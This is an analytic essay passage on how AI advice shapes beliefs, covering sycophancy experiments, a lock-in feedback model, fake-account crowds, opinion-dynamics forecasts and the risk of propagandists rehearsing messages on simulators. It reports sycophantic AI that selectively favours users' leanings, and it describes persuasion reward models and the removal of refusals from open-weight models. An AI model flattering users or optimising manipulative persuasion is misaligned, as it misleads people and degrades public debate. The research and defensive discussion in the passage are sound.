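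Conlon and Schwardmann found that AI advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together, contrary to what these models predict. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or whether to support a policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an AI, which was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported their leaning. Even so, the gap between people with opposite leanings was 0.22 standard deviations smaller among those who used the AI than among those who decided without it. A more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less but didn't widen it. Of 249 researchers asked for a prediction, 82% had expected AI advice to widen the gap.

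Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, keeping the useful information in the answer. If this is right, the ideal reasoner goes wrong only by failing to notice how the AI selects its evidence. It is unclear how well people notice this. Rathje and colleagues' participants thought sycophantic chatbots were unbiased, and Stanford University (2026) reports that Cheng and colleagues' participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI as equally objective. But frequent users of AI converged more than others in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, as they would if experience taught them to discount flattery.

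The effect of flattery probably also depends on the kind of question. A chatbot can add facts to a decision about investments, but in a quarrel between friends it has only one side's account, so it can offer little besides agreement. Flattery may therefore do the most harm to people's beliefs about their own lives, including the belief that they have a special mission or secret enemies. Founders of new religions have sometimes held such beliefs, and a simulation based on the average user would miss them.

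### Convergence and the lock-in hypothesis

The 0.22 standard deviation result is also some of the best evidence of convergence in people. Convergence was partly beneficial in this experiment, since people who used the AI were more accurate on questions with a correct answer. But a whole population could converge on an error and then be unable to correct it.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) provides the main model of how AI could shift what people believe. In the model, many people and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making observations, which contain random errors. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, and each person combines that report with their own observations. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice and become too confident.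 The AI learns from their inflated confidence, and its next report makes them even more confident.

Let N be the number of people plus the AI, λ₁ the AI's trust in each person, and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means taking the other's stated certainty at face value, and 0 means ignoring it. On each trip from the people to the AI and back, the certainty in the loop grows or shrinks by a factor of

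(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

With 100 people and a trust of 0.1 in both directions, each trip multiplies the circulating certainty by a factor of 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If trust is 0.08, the factor is 0.64, and only about a tenth of the original certainty is left after five trips. If trust is 0.12, the factor is 1.44, and the certainty is about six times as large after five trips. New observations arrive at a steady rate, so the growing certainty soon far outweighs them, and the group keeps believing whatever its early observations suggested. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge to the truth if the factor is at most 1 and do not if it is higher.

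With a billion users, the condition for lock-in looks very easy to meet. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows. Their model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users. The proof shows only that the group misses the exact value, possibly by very little. If people's errors are independent, the average of 100 first observations is typically off by only a tenth as much as a single one. Lock-in is more dangerous when people share an error from the start or when the AI is itself biased.

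Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process with 100 agents and an "authority", all running on GPT-4.1 Nano. In each round, the authority summarized what the agents believed, and the agents updated their beliefs. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the scale. On one topic, their average rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

Averaging would have left that group near 0.5, so something besides the feedback loop as described must have moved it. One likely cause is the leaning of the model, which was used for both the agents and the authority. To test this, researchers could replace the authority's summary with one from an unrelated group, or run the agents and the authority on models with opposite leanings.

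Evidence from real users is suggestive but indirect. Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of GPT, and measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in what people wrote. Over the year, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downward at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Among heavy users followed individually, all six measures of diversity shifted downward after new versions, but only two of the shifts were statistically significant.

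The data show what people brought up with a chatbot, which can change even if their beliefs don't. For example, someone who learns that a new version is good at summarizing court rulings may start writing to it mostly about rulings. To find out whether beliefs converge, researchers would have to survey the same users repeatedly and give some of them the new version later than others.

### Fake crowds

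Suppose a person reads 20 posts about a proposed law, 12 against it and 8 in favor. If somebody uses fake accounts to add 10 posts in favor, the posts go from 60% against to 60% in favor, although no real person has changed their mind. People who follow the majority may then change theirs.

Studies with human participants have tested the parts of such a campaign more than a whole campaign. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* that people change their attitudes after reading AI-written messages, even on polarized issues such as an assault weapons ban. Their three experiments had 4,829 participants in total.

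Hiding that the author is an AI may make little difference by itself. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, an AI was about equally persuasive whether the researchers introduced it as an AI or as a human expert. Hiding who controls the account could matter more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that an AI is less persuasive when people believe it is politically biased, and people get no warning of bias from a fake account that looks like an ordinary neighbor's.

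None of this measures how the number of accounts making an argument affects what people believe. To measure that, researchers would have to show people the same arguments from one account or from several and compare the results. In De Marzo and colleagues' simulations, a temporary block of committed agents permanently changed the majority's choice, but the other agents could see everybody's choice and had no memory. People on a real forum have friends elsewhere and can leave, so the result doesn't indicate how large a fake crowd would have to be to change their majority view. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that verification systems limit how many people an AI can reach, however persuasive it is.

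### How attachment changes the forecast

Even if a researcher knew exactly how much one conversation changes people's minds, the long-term effect would depend on what pulls them back. Suppose a population's average stance is 0 and an AI always argues for 1. In each round, people give the AI 5% of the weight they give to others. They mix evenly, so the remaining 95% goes to the population's average, m. If everyone also has an attachment a to their initial view, as in Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, the next average is

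m(t+1) = a × 0 + (1 − a)(0.05 × 1 + 0.95 m(t))

The average stops changing when m(t+1) = m(t), which gives

m = 0.05(1 − a) / (1 − 0.95(1 − a))

| Attachment | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Without attachment, the AI eventually converts everyone, even if its weight is 0.1% instead of 5%, though more slowly. With an attachment of 0.1, opinion moves less than a third of the way toward the AI's position and stops. After one round, however, the two populations are almost indistinguishable, so an experiment that measures opinion right after a single conversation can't determine which long-run outcome to expect.

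Attachment matters just as much if the AI takes no side and only repeats the population's average. Suppose people talk only to this AI, giving 5% of the weight to its answer and 95% to their own current view. The average stays at 0, but the differences between people disappear without attachment, shrink by 31% with an attachment of 0.1, and shrink by 5% with an attachment of 0.5.

Researchers could try to estimate attachment from how much persuasion fades by a follow-up, such as the fall from 12.9 to 1.9 points. But people may return to their old opinion because they are attached to it or because their friends still hold it. The forecast depends on which explanation is right, because if friends are responsible, the effect would last much longer in a campaign that reached them too. Experiments on scattered individuals can't separate the explanations, but researchers could randomly assign whole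 groups of friends and check whether persuasion fades more slowly when everyone in a group has talked to the AI.

### From experiments to a forecast

A researcher could simulate both the AI and the people with language models. *Technological folie à deux* does this on a small scale, with a chatbot and a simulated user who worries about colleagues not inviting them to lunch. Their messages became more paranoid as they talked. The simulation identifies a process worth studying in people, but it can't show how often real users respond this way. If simulated citizens converge too easily, as the agents without fine-tuning did in *DEBATE*, researchers would overestimate the influence of almost any AI adviser.

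It is safer to let a language model write the AI's messages, as it would in reality, and to take people's responses from experiments. A defensible forecast could then proceed as follows:

1. Choose one question, one population and one period, and say what the AI replaces, such as a search engine, a campaign leaflet or no advice at all.
2. Take the size and persistence of the effect from experiments with randomly assigned groups of people.
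3. Measure how many people discuss the question with AI, how often and for how long.
4. Simulate how the change spreads from person to person, using several update rules and the full range of plausible attachments.
5. Publish the whole range of results before the outcome, along with a forecast of no change for comparison.
6. Survey the same people later, including some who had no contact with the AI.

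Suppose a campaign gets 10% of a population to have one conversation like those in the 2026 experiments. The average opinion then rises by 10% of 12.9 points, or about 1.3 points. If nobody influences anyone else, the lasting effect of 1.9 points leaves the average 0.19 points higher several months later. The uncertainty range for the lasting effect is 0.4 to 3.3 points, which gives a range of 0.04 to 0.33 points for the increase.

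But if the effect fades because people average their opinions with those of their friends, their friends' opinions shift too. When everyone has equal influence, the change spreads through the population, and the average stays 1.3 points higher. The forecast therefore ranges from 0.04 to 1.3 points, mostly because it is unclear why persuasion fades.

Two other considerations lower the estimate. The median conversation in the experiments lasted 14 minutes, and few people would give a campaign that much time without payment. A rival campaign with the same technology and reach could cancel much of the effect.

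Surveys may be unable to check such a forecast. If opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 30, two surveys would need about 4,300 people each for a change of 1.3 points to be twice its standard error. For a change of 0.19 points, each would need about 200,000. Other events also change opinion between the surveys. A better test is to introduce the AI at randomly assigned times in different regions and compare them, which at least removes the effect of events that influence all regions alike. If even that is too imprecise to detect an effect, the researcher can still report an upper limit on its size.

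### Could propagandists rehearse with these simulators?

A simulator that could predict which messages persuade people would also be useful to anyone who wants to mislead them. A propagandist could test thousands of messages on simulated people and release only the most successful, without running a visible test on the public.

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest how much such rehearsal might help. The researchers used 56,283 conversations with people to train a reward model, a program that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and the reward model chose one. This made open-weight models 2.3 points more persuasive, but companies' own models only about 0.6 points more. The small model Llama 3.1 8B improved from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. Rehearsal can therefore help people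 with limited resources catch up, though here it required a lot of data from real people.

One reply to the objection is that methods for steering opinion are already public. For instance, the review by Starnini and colleagues has sections on opinion maximization and adversarial approaches. But this reply addresses only part of the danger, because choosing whom to influence in a network where numbers represent people's opinions is a different skill from finding words that persuade people.

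Another reply is that the simulators are too inaccurate to be dangerous, and Pohl and colleagues did find that language models couldn't rank comments by how much they persuaded people. But anyone who makes this argument can't also recommend the simulators for planning a defense. Inaccuracy may even favor propagandists, who can release a hundred messages and lose little if ninety fail, whereas a health agency that acts on one wrong forecast may lose the public's trust.

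A stronger reply is that propagandists can already test messages on real people by running several versions of an advertisement and comparing the responses. Withholding simulators would barely hinder them, while defenders need a way to study fake crowds without deceiving the public. This is a good reason to publish research on how beliefs spread through networks, but a much weaker reason to publish a reward model trained for persuasion, which can improve messages without further testing. Researchers can report how well such a model works and which defenses succeed against it without releasing the model or its best messages.

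AI companies can also make their models harder to misuse. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two thirds, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Neither safeguard stops a propagandist who runs an open-weight model and can remove its refusals and write its instructions.
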